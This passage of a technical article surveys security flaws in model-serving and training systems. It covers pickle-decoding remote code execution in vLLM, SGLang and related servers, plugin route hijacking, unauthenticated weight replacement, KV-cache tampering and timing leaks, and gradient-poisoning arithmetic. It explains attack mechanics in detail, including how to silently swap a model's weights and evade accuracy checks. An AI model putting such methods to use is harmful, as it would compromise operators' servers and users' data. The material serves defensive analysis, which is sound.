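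These checks are easy to get wrong when they rely on metadata supplied with the argument. By default, vLLM rejects audio files longer than 600 seconds, and it calculates the length by dividing the number of samples by the sample rate in the file's header. Two hours of single-channel audio recorded at 16,000 samples per second contains 115.2 million samples. If the header falsely gives the rate as 200,000, the calculated length is 576 seconds and the file passes, although decoding it at four bytes per sample would take about 461 MB of memory. vLLM therefore has a separate limit on the decoded size, 256 MiB by default, which catches the file because it does not depend on the stated rate.

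Requests to vLLM can include settings that change how the server loads, resizes and samples images, video or audio. An untrusted caller could use these settings to consume excessive memory or processor time, so vLLM now rejects them in users' requests by default. Operators can still choose values for the whole server, or accept users' values if they trust everyone who can call the server.

#### Listed functions that give the caller too much

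A developer might register a TensorFlow function called "load_examples", which takes a file path as text and returns the file's contents. The training program calls it with the path of its own data, but the server also runs it for a stranger who supplies the path of a private key, because the name is in the table and the argument has the right type. The table limits the stranger to this one function, but the function can read any file that the server's account can read. A registered function that takes and runs a shell command is worse, since it gives strangers the same power as Ray Jobs does.

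The developer can fix "load_examples" by treating its argument the same way. The function could accept a short label, such as "training" or "validation", and look up the matching folder in a second closed table on the server, so the caller would never supply a path.

Restricting input to a fixed list is harder when users have good reasons to supply their own values. People who use vLLM to ask questions about an image can give its web address, and the server fetches the image. Developers cannot list every image in advance, so vLLM lets operators list the domains from which the server may fetch files. An approved website can still redirect the server to an address that is not on the list, so the vLLM developers suggest that operators also turn off redirects.

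Loading new weights involves a similar choice. While the server is running, vLLM can load a LoRA adapter, a small file that adjusts a model's behaviour without replacing all its weights. The web path for this has a fixed name and does a single job, but whoever calls it changes how the model answers other people. vLLM's developers state that this operation is not secure. They leave it off unless the operator enables two separate settings, and recommend that only trusted administrators be able to reach it. SGLang's option to load weights from disk raises the same question about who may decide which weights the server uses.

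Some functions can do harm without any arguments. vLLM's gRPC port has a Control service whose listed methods can pause generation, put the engine to sleep or shut it down. These methods are safe when the operator calls them, but checking arguments would not make them safe for strangers to call, because shutting down the engine is what the shutdown method is for. A table of method names does not distinguish operators from other callers, and TensorFlow's Call request has no field that identifies the caller. If some listed functions are suitable only for operators, the server also needs authorization, or a separate port that only operators can reach.

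List makes such functions easier to find. Anyone who connects to TensorFlow's RPC server can use it to get every method's name and the types of its inputs and outputs. A method called "load_examples" that takes text and returns text would be an obvious one to try. Hiding the list helps only a little, because a caller who already knows a method's name can use it without the list, and an open-source program's method names are visible in its code. Removing List could also inconvenience legitimate users, because a TensorFlow client created in eager mode requests the list on startup and raises an error if the request takes too long. A private method name gives some protection against casual probing, but a developer should not register a function that is safe only while its name stays secret.

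#### Plugins that replace a name

A client that calls "addition" relies on that name always referring to the same function, but it cannot detect which function the server runs. Anyone who can change the server's method table can therefore change what every client's calls do, without altering the clients.

vLLM's endpoint plugins show how this can happen. An endpoint plugin adds web paths to vLLM's server, and nothing stops a plugin from choosing a path that vLLM already uses. If it chose `/v1/chat/completions`, the path for ordinary conversations, its code could receive every user's prompt and write every answer. Users would notice nothing unless the answers looked odd. vLLM's developers warn that a malicious or faulty plugin can silently replace a core path's behaviour in this way.

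It is less certain which path the server uses when a plugin simply adds a duplicate. The server attaches plugins' paths after its own, and according to vLLM's documentation the later one takes precedence. However, FastAPI, the web library that vLLM uses, ordinarily tries paths in the order in which they were added and uses the first match, which would select vLLM's own path. An operator can find out by testing the installed version. The order hardly matters if the plugin is malicious, because vLLM gives it the whole web application so that it can add paths, and its code runs inside the server's process, where it can alter existing paths directly.

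The protection therefore has to come before the plugin runs. vLLM loads an endpoint plugin only if the operator names it in the VLLM_PLUGINS setting. If the setting is absent, vLLM's loader ignores any endpoint plugins it finds and logs a warning with their names. Other kinds of plugin all load unless the operator sets VLLM_PLUGINS to restrict them. The developers made the rule stricter for endpoint plugins because they add functions that people can reach over the network.

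This allowlist has its own weakness because it approves names rather than code. A plugin's author chooses its name when packaging it, and the operator's approval also covers any later version published under that name, even if the code has changed. If two installed packages use the same name for an endpoint plugin, the loader imports both and keeps the one it reached last. There is also no central collection of reviewed plugins. According to a reply in *Community plugin library*, a thread on the vLLM forum, authors usually distribute plugins as independent packages through GitHub or PyPI, the public index of Python packages. To approve particular code, an operator has to pin the package's version and review its contents.

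Endpoint plugins often come with a general plugin, a separate type that adds methods to the workers. vLLM's security guide warns that approving the endpoint plugin does not restrict the general plugin. The loader is somewhat stricter than this warning suggests, because the `VLLM_PLUGINS` setting filters both types. If an operator lists only the endpoint plugin, the general plugin does not load, and the new web path may then fail because the workers lack the method it needs. If the operator has not used the setting, every installed general plugin loads in every worker. Any method that a general plugin adds is immediately callable through `collective_rpc`, because attribute lookup has no registration step where someone could refuse it.

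vLLM's developers advise plugin authors to put their paths under a separate prefix, and suggest that operators inspect the server's list of paths after it starts. This would reveal an accidental clash between a plugin and the core server, and an automatic check for duplicates, which the developers have listed as future work, would do so more reliably. Neither would necessarily detect a plugin that left the path alone and changed the function behind it.

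## Messages that run code when they are decoded

A fixed table of allowed methods protects a server only if the server can decode a message without running code specified by the sender. Pickle does not meet this condition because a pickled message contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can include function calls. The decoder makes those calls before the server reads the method name.

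### How decoding a pickle calls a function

Most objects in a Python program are more than text and numbers. An image request, for example, might be an instance of a class that the server's developers wrote, containing a prompt, a width, a height and a tensor. To rebuild it on another machine, the decoder needs the name of the function that creates it and the arguments to pass, so pickle writes both into the message. For the image request, the message amounts to a list of steps: import the request class, create an instance, set the prompt to "a red boat", set the width to 512.

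In such a step, a sender can name any function that the receiving process can import, including one that runs a shell command, and supply the command as its argument. The decoder calls it just as it would call the request class. Orca Security, a cloud-security software company, explains that pickle's decoder has no sandbox, allowlist or type check, and that nothing in the bytes distinguishes a hostile instruction from a harmless one. Python's documentation warns programmers never to decode untrusted data with pickle. Cloudpickle, which Ray uses, and dill both extend pickle and carry the same risk.

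PyTorch's RPC package also calls functions that a sender chooses, but the worker calls them by design, in step 4 (execution). Pickle calls such functions in step 2 (decoding), whatever the purpose of the interface.

Safe decoding therefore matters most on interfaces with a narrow purpose. A safer message format would change little on Ray's Jobs interface, which runs shell commands anyway. On a port meant only for image-generation requests, a stranger should be able to do no more harm than wasting GPU time, but if the server decodes those requests with pickle, the stranger can run any program with the server account's permissions.

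### Why a method allowlist comes too late

Suppose a worker accepts only two methods, "generate" and "status", and its messages arrive as pickles. A stranger connects and sends a hostile message.

1. The worker accepts the connection.
2. It decodes the message. The decoder reaches the hostile instruction and runs the stranger's command.
3. The worker looks for a method name in the decoded result, finds nothing on its list and refuses the request.
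4. It executes no method.
5. It returns an error.

The allowlist has worked as designed, and the log shows a rejected request. By then the command had already run, in step 2.

An attacker can also run code without causing an error. SGLang includes a script that replays pickled crash reports, and the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US body that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, wrote a demonstration attack on it. According to Orca, the hostile file runs its code and then yields a valid but empty list of requests, so the script continues normally and the operator may notice nothing. An attacker could do the same to the worker with a message that runs code and then decodes into an ordinary "status" request.

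Developers sometimes send the method name as plain text ahead of the pickled arguments so that the worker can refuse an unknown name without decoding anything. But an attacker can send an accepted name, such as "status", and put the hostile instruction in the arguments. Checking the type of the decoded object also comes too late, because the decoder has already followed the instructions by then. One of SGLang's servers wraps its decoding in an error handler, but the handler can only deal with errors after the code has run.

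A useful check has to examine the raw bytes before decoding, or be part of the decoder.

### ShadowMQ: the same mistake in several servers

In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security found that Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its Llama models, let anyone who could reach one of its network sockets run code on the server. Llama Stack's processes exchanged messages through ZeroMQ, whose Python library has a convenience method that receives a message and unpickles it in one step. Llama Stack used this method on a socket that did not authenticate callers. Meta fixed the flaw, CVE-2024-50050, by replacing pickle with a JSON-based format.

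The researchers then found nearly identical code in other programs that serve models: vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server, and Microsoft's research framework Sarathi-Serve. They named the pattern ShadowMQ and attributed its spread to copied code. SGLang's vulnerable file begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's server contains logic taken from both vLLM and SGLang.

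This evidence is good for SGLang and Modular, but Oligo gives no similar lineage for the code at Meta or Nvidia, where developers may have made the mistake independently. The mistake is easy to make because the convenience method is shorter to write than a safe alternative and, as Oligo notes, documentation rarely warns about it. Code-generation tools such as ChatGPT also tend to reproduce common examples, safe or not.

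Copying also explains why fixes did not spread as the flaw did. A fix in vLLM does not change a file that SGLang's developers adapted earlier, so each project needed its own report and had to choose its own remedy. Modular moved to MessagePack, a compact binary format that can represent roughly the same kinds of values as JSON. Nvidia added a cryptographic check on incoming messages. When Oligo published its account, it described SGLang's fixes as incomplete and Sarathi-Serve as still vulnerable.

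Oligo also reports finding thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to production servers. Many programs use ZeroMQ without pickle, so the number of servers that would run a stranger's code could be far smaller.

### vLLM: a victim that connects outwards

The flaw that Oligo reported in vLLM, CVE-2025-30165, is harder to exploit than the others because the vulnerable machine never accepts a connection, so an attacker can't send it a message directly. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, the flaw affects vLLM's older engine, V0, when a job uses tensor parallelism across several machines. Each secondary machine connects to the primary, subscribes to its messages and decodes them with pickle.

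An attacker can exploit the flaw in two ways. The first is to take control of the primary machine and send hostile messages to all the others, which compromises the whole job. The second is to redirect a secondary machine's connection. Machines on a local network send requests to find out which hardware address belongs to which network address, and an attacker on the same network can send false replies (a technique called ARP cache poisoning). The secondary machine then subscribes to the attacker's computer and decodes what it receives.

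The flaw has a CVSS score of 8.0, which is high but not critical, because the scorers assumed that the attacker is on a neighbouring network and already has some privileges. Most flaws in which a server listens for pickled messages score 9 or more, because anyone who can reach the port can attack.

vLLM's maintainers decided not to fix it. V0 has been off by default since version 0.8.0, they do not expect many people to use tensor parallelism across machines, and the repair would have been "fairly invasive". They recommend a secure network to anyone who still uses this arrangement. A job that follows vLLM's usual advice and keeps tensor parallelism inside each machine appears to escape the flaw altogether.

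The decision not to patch V0 is defensible. A patch reaches only people who upgrade, and they get the newer engine, V1, unless they deliberately turn V0 back on. The patch would have helped only the few who did that and also split a model's layers across machines, and its benefit to them would have been limited. A secure network should already stop forged replies to address lookups. It cannot stop an attacker who controls the primary machine, but removing pickle might not have stopped that attacker either, because vLLM's driver could also send workers whole functions to run.

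The maintainers' advice still leaves a gap, because the primary often runs the web server that receives end users' requests, which makes it the machine outsiders are most likely to attack. Even in a well-isolated network, one machine may be exposed to the public and completely trusted by the rest.

Oligo describes the flaw as critical and "fixed" by the change of default engine. That is true for anyone who upgraded and kept the defaults, but misleading for anyone running V0, who has no repaired version to install. OSV lists 0.8.5.post1 as the last affected version, though the next release did not necessarily repair the old engine. V1 is exempt from the flaw, but vLLM still uses pickle in the message queue described in the first section, over the same kind of outward connection.

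### SGLang: a fixed release and more flaws

SGLang has had the longest series of these flaws. GitLab's *CVE-2025-10164* (2025) describes a September 2025 flaw in a web endpoint that updates a model's weights from serialized tensors. The vendor did not respond to the report, and a working exploit was already public.

#### What Orca found

On 4 February 2026 Igor Stepansky of Orca found two more and reported them to SGLang and CERT/CC. CVE-2026-3059 is in SGLang's multimodal generation module, which produces images and video. Starting the module also starts a broker, a small server that accepts jobs and passes them to the scheduler. The broker listened on every network interface and passed each message straight to pickle. SGLang had a setting for the broker's address, but the code ignored it.

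CVE-2026-3060 has the same cause, in a part of SGLang that different developers maintain. SGLang can run its encoders, which turn images into numbers that a language model can process, separately from the scheduler. One method of sending the encoders' results used pickle over an open ZeroMQ socket.

Both flaws have a base score of 9.8. Orca explains that this score describes the severity once the affected features are running. Operators have to enable those features, so an ordinary server that handles only text is not affected.

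In Orca's timeline, the maintainers take no part in the disclosure. CERT/CC opened a case on 9 February and invited them to join. It contacted them directly on 17 February, without success, and later planned to ask CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, for help. By 2 March, CERT/CC had written a patch itself. In an account published five weeks after the discovery, Stepansky wrote that the maintainers had never replied and that no fix was available.

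#### The fix that CERT/CC names

CERT/CC's note on the same flaws, last revised on 7 April, states that SGLang version 0.5.10 addresses them. This does not conflict with Orca's account, which describes a different date. OSV's *CVE-2026-3059* (2026) and *CVE-2026-3060* (2026) agree with CERT/CC, listing 0.5.9 as the last affected version. An operator who read only Orca's account would think that upgrading was pointless.

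CERT/CC's note does not describe what changed in 0.5.10. Orca examined CERT/CC's proposed patch in detail. The patch bound the broker to the local machine by default, which alone would have stopped remote attacks. It also replaced pickle with MessagePack, but still used pickle for any message that failed to decode as MessagePack.

The fallback was meant to keep older components working during the change. It also let the sender choose the server's decoder, because a pickle does not parse as valid MessagePack and so went to the dangerous decoder. PyTorch's RPC package gives the sender the same kind of choice. Orca considered the fallback acceptable temporarily if the broker accepted only local connections. It saw the lasting fix as replacing more than twenty uses of pickle's decoder across SGLang's code.

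#### Flaws reported after the fix

Later events support Orca's diagnosis. Antiproof's *Three RCEs in SGLang* describes two more decoding flaws. Antiproof reported them on 10 March, along with the broker flaw, which it had found independently. CVE-2026-7301 is in the scheduler behind the broker. The scheduler has its own socket that reads pickle data, and the socket's exposure depends on the address the operator chooses. Antiproof says that the code defaults to the local machine but that every serving example in SGLang's installation guide uses all interfaces, whereas CERT/CC says the default is all interfaces. Either way, an operator who followed the guide's serving examples would have the socket listening on all interfaces.

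CVE-2026-7304 affects how SGLang handles user requests and does not involve an internal port. SGLang lets users send a custom logit processor, a function that adjusts the model's scores for possible next words. The request is ordinary JSON, but one field contains the function encoded with dill, which the server decodes. Although the feature is off by default, Antiproof notes that SGLang's documentation recommends enabling it for the DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4 models.

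When CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) came out in May, there was no patch for either flaw and the maintainers had not responded. (The path traversal flaw concerns file uploads and has nothing to do with decoding.)

In July, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) reported another ZeroMQ socket that reads pickle data (CVE-2026-14890). The socket belongs to an optional backup system for models that spread groups of weights called experts over several GPUs. CERT/CC again reported no patch and no reply, but it credited the maintainers with starting to move the program's internal messages to MessagePack. Those messages still used pickle by default, through a setting called SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC.

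CERT/CC published six more flaws on 30 July, again without patches, and repeated its advice to turn the setting off. SGLang's *Environment Variables*, a long list of the program's settings, did not include this one on 3 December 2026. Its absence does not show whether the developers had removed the setting or changed its default.

A breach at NEAR AI, a company that sells access to AI models, shows what an attacker can gain by running code on such a server, although pickle may not have been the cause. According to The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026), the attacker entered one of the company's servers through a remote code execution flaw in SGLang, then reached an older internal system and downloaded the account details of about 100 users. The attacker also gained access to 18 AI agents, including their chat histories, and to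 logs containing the keys of two customers.

For a time on 8 November, the attacker could also have watched users' requests as the server processed them, including requests in the company's confidential mode. That mode uses hardware to keep data from the machine's operator, but NEAR AI pointed out that it does not protect against a flaw in the software running inside the protected area. The Block does not identify the SGLang flaw, so the breach is not a proven case of an attack through message decoding.

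### The flaws compared

The table lists the flaws in rough order of disclosure. A dash means that Oligo gives no score. Antiproof assigned the scores for CVE-2026-7301 and CVE-2026-7304. The score for CVE-2026-14890 comes from *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, and the 9.8 for CVE-2026-15969 comes from OSV's *CVE-2026-15969* (2026).

| Component | Score | What an attacker needs | Fix |
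|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack, CVE-2024-50050 | — | Access to the ZeroMQ socket | JSON in place of pickle |
| vLLM, V0 engine, CVE-2025-30165 | 8.0 | Control of the primary machine, or a way to impersonate it | None for V0; V1 is unaffected |
| TensorRT-LLM, CVE-2025-23254 | 9.3 | Access to the ZeroMQ socket | Signature check on messages |
| Max Server, CVE-2025-60455 | — | Access to the ZeroMQ socket | MessagePack in place of pickle |
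| Sarathi-Serve, no CVE number | — | Access to the ZeroMQ socket | None when Oligo published |
| SGLang broker, CVE-2026-3059 | 9.8 | Multimodal generation enabled; access to the broker's port | Version 0.5.10 |
| SGLang encoder transfer, CVE-2026-3060 | 9.8 | Separate encoders enabled, with ZeroMQ; access to the port | Version 0.5.10 |
| SGLang crash-report script, CVE-2026-3989 | 7.8 | An operator who replays the attacker's file | Version 0.5.10 |
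| SGLang scheduler, CVE-2026-7301 | 9.8 | Multimodal generation enabled; access to the scheduler's port | None in May 2026 |
| SGLang custom logit processor, CVE-2026-7304 | 9.8 | The feature enabled; access to the public interface | None in May 2026 |
| SGLang expert backup, CVE-2026-14890 | 9.1 | The feature enabled; access to its port | None in July 2026 |
| SGLang adapter loading, CVE-2026-15969 | 9.8 | Access to the web path that loads adapters | None in July 2026 |

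### Typed formats

JSON, MessagePack and protocol buffers encode values, and their messages contain no instructions to call functions. A JSON decoder can produce text, numbers, true or false, an empty value, lists, and dictionaries, which pair names with values. The receiving program's code then determines what to build from them. The picture request would arrive as a dictionary containing a prompt, a width and a height, and the server's own code would create the request object. If a stranger wrote the name of a dangerous function in the prompt, the server would treat it as text describing the picture.

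CERT/CC recommends this approach, and it is the only one of the main remedies that removes the function call from decoding instead of controlling who may trigger it. It requires more work from developers. Pickle lets them send any Python object without describing it first, but with a typed format they have to define the fields of each message, convert tensors to raw bytes and back, and update both ends when a field changes. Orca attributes pickle's popularity in machine learning to the convenience of skipping these steps. It counts more than twenty uses of pickle in SGLang, which gives some idea of how much code a project might have to rewrite.

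A typed format protects only the data that uses it. The custom logit processor's request was valid JSON, so an inspector looking for pickled network messages might have passed it, but the server decoded one of its fields with dill. The text arguments of vLLM's `collective_rpc` carry the same risk. A reviewer checking whether a server is safe has to find out how the program uses every field, and searching the code for unsafe decoders is usually quicker than tracing each field.

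### Signed messages

Nvidia's fix for TensorRT-LLM was a hash-based message authentication code (HMAC). The sender and receiver share a secret key. The sender uses the key to compute a short code from the message, then sends the code with the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and checks that the codes match. Someone without the key cannot produce the right code for a new message, and changing even one byte of an existing message makes its code wrong.

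In the five-step trace, the server should check the authentication code after connection and before decoding. If it decoded the message first, the check would have the same problem as the method allowlist. The code must also cover everything the server will decode, or an attacker could alter any bytes it left out.

Signing lets developers keep pickle, so they can still send functions and complex objects, and it can be a much smaller change than redesigning every message. But everyone who holds the key can run code on every machine that accepts it. In vLLM's V0 engine, signing would have stopped an attacker who impersonated the primary machine and lacked the key, but not one who had taken over the primary, where the key has to be available to the software. The processes also need a safe way to receive the key when the job starts. A plain HMAC does not prevent an eavesdropper from recording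 a valid command and sending it again later, so each message also needs a number or a time that the receiver checks.

### Restricted decoders

Python lets programmers replace the step in pickle's decoder that looks up a function by name. The new step can refuse some names, which keeps the message format the same but limits which functions the decoder can call. How much protection this gives depends on which names the new step refuses.

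SGLang's version, SafeUnpickler, used a denylist, which blocks the functions it lists and permits all others. CERT/CC reports that the list was incomplete, and that a stranger could bypass it and run any command through the web path that loads LoRA adapters from tensors (CVE-2026-15969). Denylists predictably fail this way because a machine-learning server can import a huge number of functions from Python and its installed packages, and an attacker needs only one harmful function that the developers missed. Installing a new package can add more such functions.

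An allowlist is much safer, because a decoder that loads weights needs only a few functions, mostly for rebuilding tensors. PyTorch offers one for `torch.load`, its function for reading saved models. With `weights_only=True`, the function is supposed to load only tensors and simple values. PyTorch's documentation described this mode as safe.

Ji'an Zhou, a security researcher, found that a hostile file could run code even with PyTorch's `weights_only` option on. OSV's *PyTorch* (2025) reproduces his advisory, GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6, published in April 2025. The flaw (CVE-2025-32434) is rated critical and affects all listed versions before 2.6.0, the release that fixed it. The advisory does not show whether a permitted function did more than the developers expected or the decoder itself had a fault.

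As Zhou points out, people used the option because they knew that loading without it was dangerous. Somebody who would have refused a stranger's model file may have accepted it because they trusted the documentation. The option still helps people who keep PyTorch up to date, since attackers had to find a flaw in it, which took skill, and a new release could fix that flaw. But it is a weak reason to accept files or messages from strangers.

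Restricted decoders also fail to protect a program that can fall back to a less restricted one. Another of the SGLang flaws that CERT/CC published on 30 July, CVE-2026-15976, is in the web path that loads new weights from disk. Its code can fall back from the safe mode to `torch.load` with `weights_only=False`, so a hostile file from a model repository can still run code.

### Choosing a remedy

The choice depends mostly on whether the interface needs to carry functions. SGLang's broker did not, because it received jobs for a model that was already loaded, and a typed format could have expressed all of them. Pickle offered nothing that the broker's legitimate users needed, and it let attackers take control of the machine. For this kind of interface, signing is a reasonable temporary measure while developers rewrite the messages, and it is better than a restricted decoder.

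Ray's tasks and PyTorch's RPC package are different because their purpose is to run functions specified by the sender. A typed format would either leave the functions out, which would remove the feature, or include them as encoded code, which would bring back the danger. A restricted decoder strict enough to be safe would block the researchers' own work. Of the three remedies, only signing keeps these interfaces useful. It controls who may run code without limiting what the code does.

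Projects that keep unsafe messages for such reasons rely on the network to keep strangers away, as vLLM's developers openly do.

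## Tampering with tensors, weights and shared state

A server that does not check who is calling may let a stranger read or change the job's data, or stop the job, even if it uses a safe message format and accepts only a fixed list of commands. The stranger does not need to run any code of their own. In servers written in C or C++, a false description of a tensor can also corrupt the program's memory and give the sender control of the machine.

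### Listening to vLLM's workers and stalling them

When vLLM spreads a model over several machines, the primary machine can broadcast messages to the others through a ZeroMQ socket. Versions 0.5.2 to 0.8.4 opened this socket on every network interface. According to OSV's *Data exposure via ZeroMQ on multi-node vLLM deployment*, any client that could reach the port received everything the primary sent to the other machines. vLLM opened the socket in every multi-machine job but used it only for tensor parallelism between machines, so a listener would have received nothing in other jobs.

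The flaw, CVE-2025-30202, has a score of 7.5 in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2016* (2026). Despite the advisory's title, the scorers counted no loss of confidentiality and based the whole score on the risk of stopping the service. vLLM broadcast the tensors through PyTorch's distributed library and sent only descriptions of them through ZeroMQ. A listener might learn that the next tensor was a row of 3,000 integers without seeing the integers. vLLM's developers judged this information useless to an attacker, though it may leak a little about how busy the server is.

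The same judgment would not hold for a queue with richer messages. In vLLM's newer engine, the driver broadcasts whole commands, including the scheduler's decisions about users' requests, so an unauthorized subscriber would learn more.

A client can also do damage by connecting and then not reading. The primary sends every subscriber its own copy of each message, and ZeroMQ queues the copies until the subscriber takes them. One idle client has little effect, but with many, the primary uses memory and time on messages that nobody reads, and the advisory warns that this could slow it down or block it. ZeroMQ's publishing sockets normally discard messages once a subscriber's queue is full, so a slowdown seems more likely than a complete stop. But the workers cannot start a step until its message arrives, so even a slowdown leaves GPUs idle.

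Version 0.8.5 fixed the flaw. Operators who could not upgrade had to keep untrusted machines off the network or let only the other vLLM machines connect to the port. The second option was awkward because vLLM chose the port number at random.

### Replacing a model's weights

In reinforcement learning, the trainer regularly sends new weights to the server that writes the answers. Developers of training frameworks used to write their own code for this transfer. Hao, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *Native RL APIs in vLLM*, describe a standard interface with four phases:

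1. The trainer asks the workers to open a transfer channel. Its request includes the network address where the trainer and workers will meet.
2. The trainer announces an update, and the workers prepare for it.
3. The trainer sends the names, number types and shapes of the weights it is about to transfer. The weights themselves travel over the channel. The trainer can repeat this phase, and can replace all the weights or only some of them.
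4. The trainer ends the update, and the workers do any remaining processing, such as quantization, which stores the weights in fewer bits.

In the usual version of this exchange, no message carries code. (A version for a trainer and server on the same GPU does use pickle. In vLLM's *IPC Engine*, the trainer sends pickled references to GPU memory inside JSON, and vLLM accepts them only if the operator turns on a setting for insecure serialization.)

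The danger is that the caller decides where the weights come from. vLLM's *Weight Transfer* documentation describes the trainer as the authority on everything the two sides must agree on. It also notes that any program that follows the published protocol can act as the trainer, even without vLLM installed. This helps people who write trainers in other languages, but it also makes it easier for a stranger who can reach the interface to act as the trainer.

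An attacker's weights would last on the server only until the trainer's next update, if that update replaces all of them, because the trainer's own copy is still clean. But the trainer may already have learned from the altered model's answers, and replacing the server's weights does not undo that. On a server that receives no updates, the attacker's weights stay until someone reloads the model.

Operators may not notice that the weights have changed. vLLM records a version number for the weights, but one of its web endpoints changes the number without touching the weights, so operators can't rely on it to confirm which weights are loaded. vLLM's developers also offer a tool that compares a model's answers and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, before and after an update. This test would probably catch a clumsy replacement, but it could miss an attack that changed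 the model's answers on a single unrelated topic.

#### Stopping a model by updating it

An attacker who only wants to stop the service doesn't need working weights. If a weight update fails partway, vLLM leaves the model half-loaded, but the server's health check still passes. A monitor that relies on this check would keep sending users to the broken model. The operator has to repeat the whole update before the server can safely generate text again.

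Pausing the server can be just as disruptive. vLLM's pause command has a "keep" mode that holds requests in progress so that they can continue after an update. Users' programs receive no error, so they wait instead of trying another server.

Weight updates can also deadlock the workers, leaving them waiting for each other forever. Hao and colleagues describe a case in an earlier design with no attacker present. One engine began generating text and waited for a second to join it, but the second had already begun a weight update and was waiting for the first. The developers now make all engines agree to pause before an update begins. This protects against bad timing between honest processes, but a stranger who announced an update and never sent the weights might still leave the workers waiting.

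#### Who can reach the update commands

An API key on vLLM's web server does not cover these paths. vLLM's documentation is inconsistent about when they exist. Its security guide lists `/update_weights` with the ordinary operational paths, not in the separate list for development mode. Its weight transfer guide and the article by Hao and colleagues both state that the web paths require development mode. Operators can check which paths their installed version offers.

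The same commands are available through the Control service on vLLM's separate gRPC port, which has no authentication or encryption. vLLM's developers intend the port for trusted helper programs that run beside the server. According to the project's security guide, the risk of weight updates is limited to those the operator has configured, so a server without a configured transfer method should not accept new weights this way. However, anyone who can reach the port could still pause the server or shut it down.

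### False entries in the shared store

The shared store that a job's processes use to find one another, such as PyTorch's TCPStore, accepts connections without authenticating them. Although its entries are plain data, a false entry can still do harm.

Suppose worker 3 writes its address to shared state, and an attacker replaces it with their own before worker 2 reads it. Worker 2 has no other source for the address, so it cannot detect the change and connects to the attacker. If the attacker passes the traffic on to worker 3, both workers may run normally while the attacker reads and alters the tensors they exchange.

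Processes also use the store to wait for one another. Each adds one to a counter when it is ready and continues once the counter equals the number of processes. In a job with sixteen workers, an attacker who adds one to the counter lets fifteen workers continue before the last is ready. They then begin an operation that needs all sixteen, so they still have to wait for the last one. If the attacker deletes or lowers the counter, the workers may wait until a time limit ends the job.

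Most of these attacks depend on timing, because changing an address in the store does not break connections the workers have already made to one another. The risk returns when a job restarts, and long training jobs restart often because machines fail.

### Caches that users and machines share

A language model computes intermediate tensors for every token (a word or part of a word) in a prompt. vLLM keeps these in its KV cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token. It divides the cache into blocks and reuses them when another prompt starts with the same text. In some deployments, one machine processes the prompt and sends the blocks to another, which generates the answer.

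vLLM does not encrypt transfers of key-value (KV) cache blocks between machines by default. An attacker who alters a block in transit changes what the model computes from a prompt without changing the prompt itself. The server's logs would still show the user's original words, and an investigator who reran the prompt on a clean server would get a normal answer. If the receiving machine reuses the altered block for other prompts, one change can affect several users. The lookup does not reveal the change because vLLM finds blocks by a hash that depends on the text and not on the numbers stored in the block.

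Cached files on disk need the same care. vLLM loads them without checking their integrity, and some are in formats that can run code.

Ordinary users can exploit a shared cache without access to internal ports. vLLM answers faster when the beginning of a prompt is already in the cache, so a user can guess the beginning of someone else's prompt, send it and time the response. vLLM's security guide cites research in which timing distinguished right from wrong guesses with only eight tokens, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. vLLM lets callers add a secret value, called a salt, to each request, and only requests with the same salt can share cached blocks. Salts make the cache less useful because users with different salts cannot share even common text.

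A caller can attach an identifier to an image or other media item so that vLLM need not hash it each time. If two callers attach the same identifier to different images, vLLM uses whichever image arrived first for both, and the later caller gets an answer about somebody else's image. A caller who deliberately copies another user's identifier can therefore learn what that user's image shows. vLLM's developers tell callers to choose long random identifiers, which prevents guessing but depends on every caller doing so. If a caller provides no identifier, vLLM hashes the image's contents, which avoids accidental collisions.

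### How one worker can choose the average

In data-parallel training, each worker computes a gradient, a list of numbers specifying how to change each weight to reduce the model's errors. The workers average their gradients, and each updates its weights with the result. A hostile worker can control this average by sending a single false gradient.

Take four workers and a model with two weights. The three honest workers compute these gradients:

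| Worker | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1 |
| B | 4 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 |
| Sum | 9 | 3 |

If the fourth worker is honest and computes (3, 1), the four add up to (12, 4) and the average is (3, 1). Now suppose the fourth worker is hostile and wants the average to be (−3, −1), which would push the model in exactly the wrong direction. The total must then be four times that, or (−12, −4). The honest workers contribute (9, 3), so the hostile worker sends the difference:

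(−12, −4) − (9, 3) = (−21, −7)

To make the average of four workers' gradients equal any target U, an attacker controlling one worker submits 4U − (A + B + C), where A, B and C are the other workers' gradients. With n workers, the false gradient is nU minus the sum of the others. Adding honest workers does not prevent the attack, though the false gradient has to be larger. If the attacker's estimate of the sum is wrong, the average of four gradients misses the target by a quarter of the error.

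Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Machine Learning with Adversaries* that no rule that adds up the workers' gradients with fixed weights can withstand even one worker that sends arbitrary values.

An attacker may not need to estimate the other workers' gradients. In ring all-reduce, a common way to average gradients, the GPUs pass partial sums around a ring. They split the gradient into pieces, and each GPU is the last to add its values to one piece. For that piece, a hostile worker receives the sum of the others' values before adding its own, and can replace the sum with any value.

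#### Averages that resist false gradients

Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, a rule that measures how far each gradient is from its nearest neighbours and uses the one with the closest neighbours, so it would ignore (−21, −7). To tolerate f hostile workers, Krum needs more than 2f + 2 workers in total. The job in the example is too small, since tolerating one hostile worker requires at least five workers.

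*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed two other methods, which take the median for each weight or discard the highest and lowest values before averaging. In the example, the median is 2.5 for the first weight (halfway between 2 and 3) and 0 for the second (halfway between −1 and 1). This result is far closer to the honest (3, 1) than the attacker wanted.

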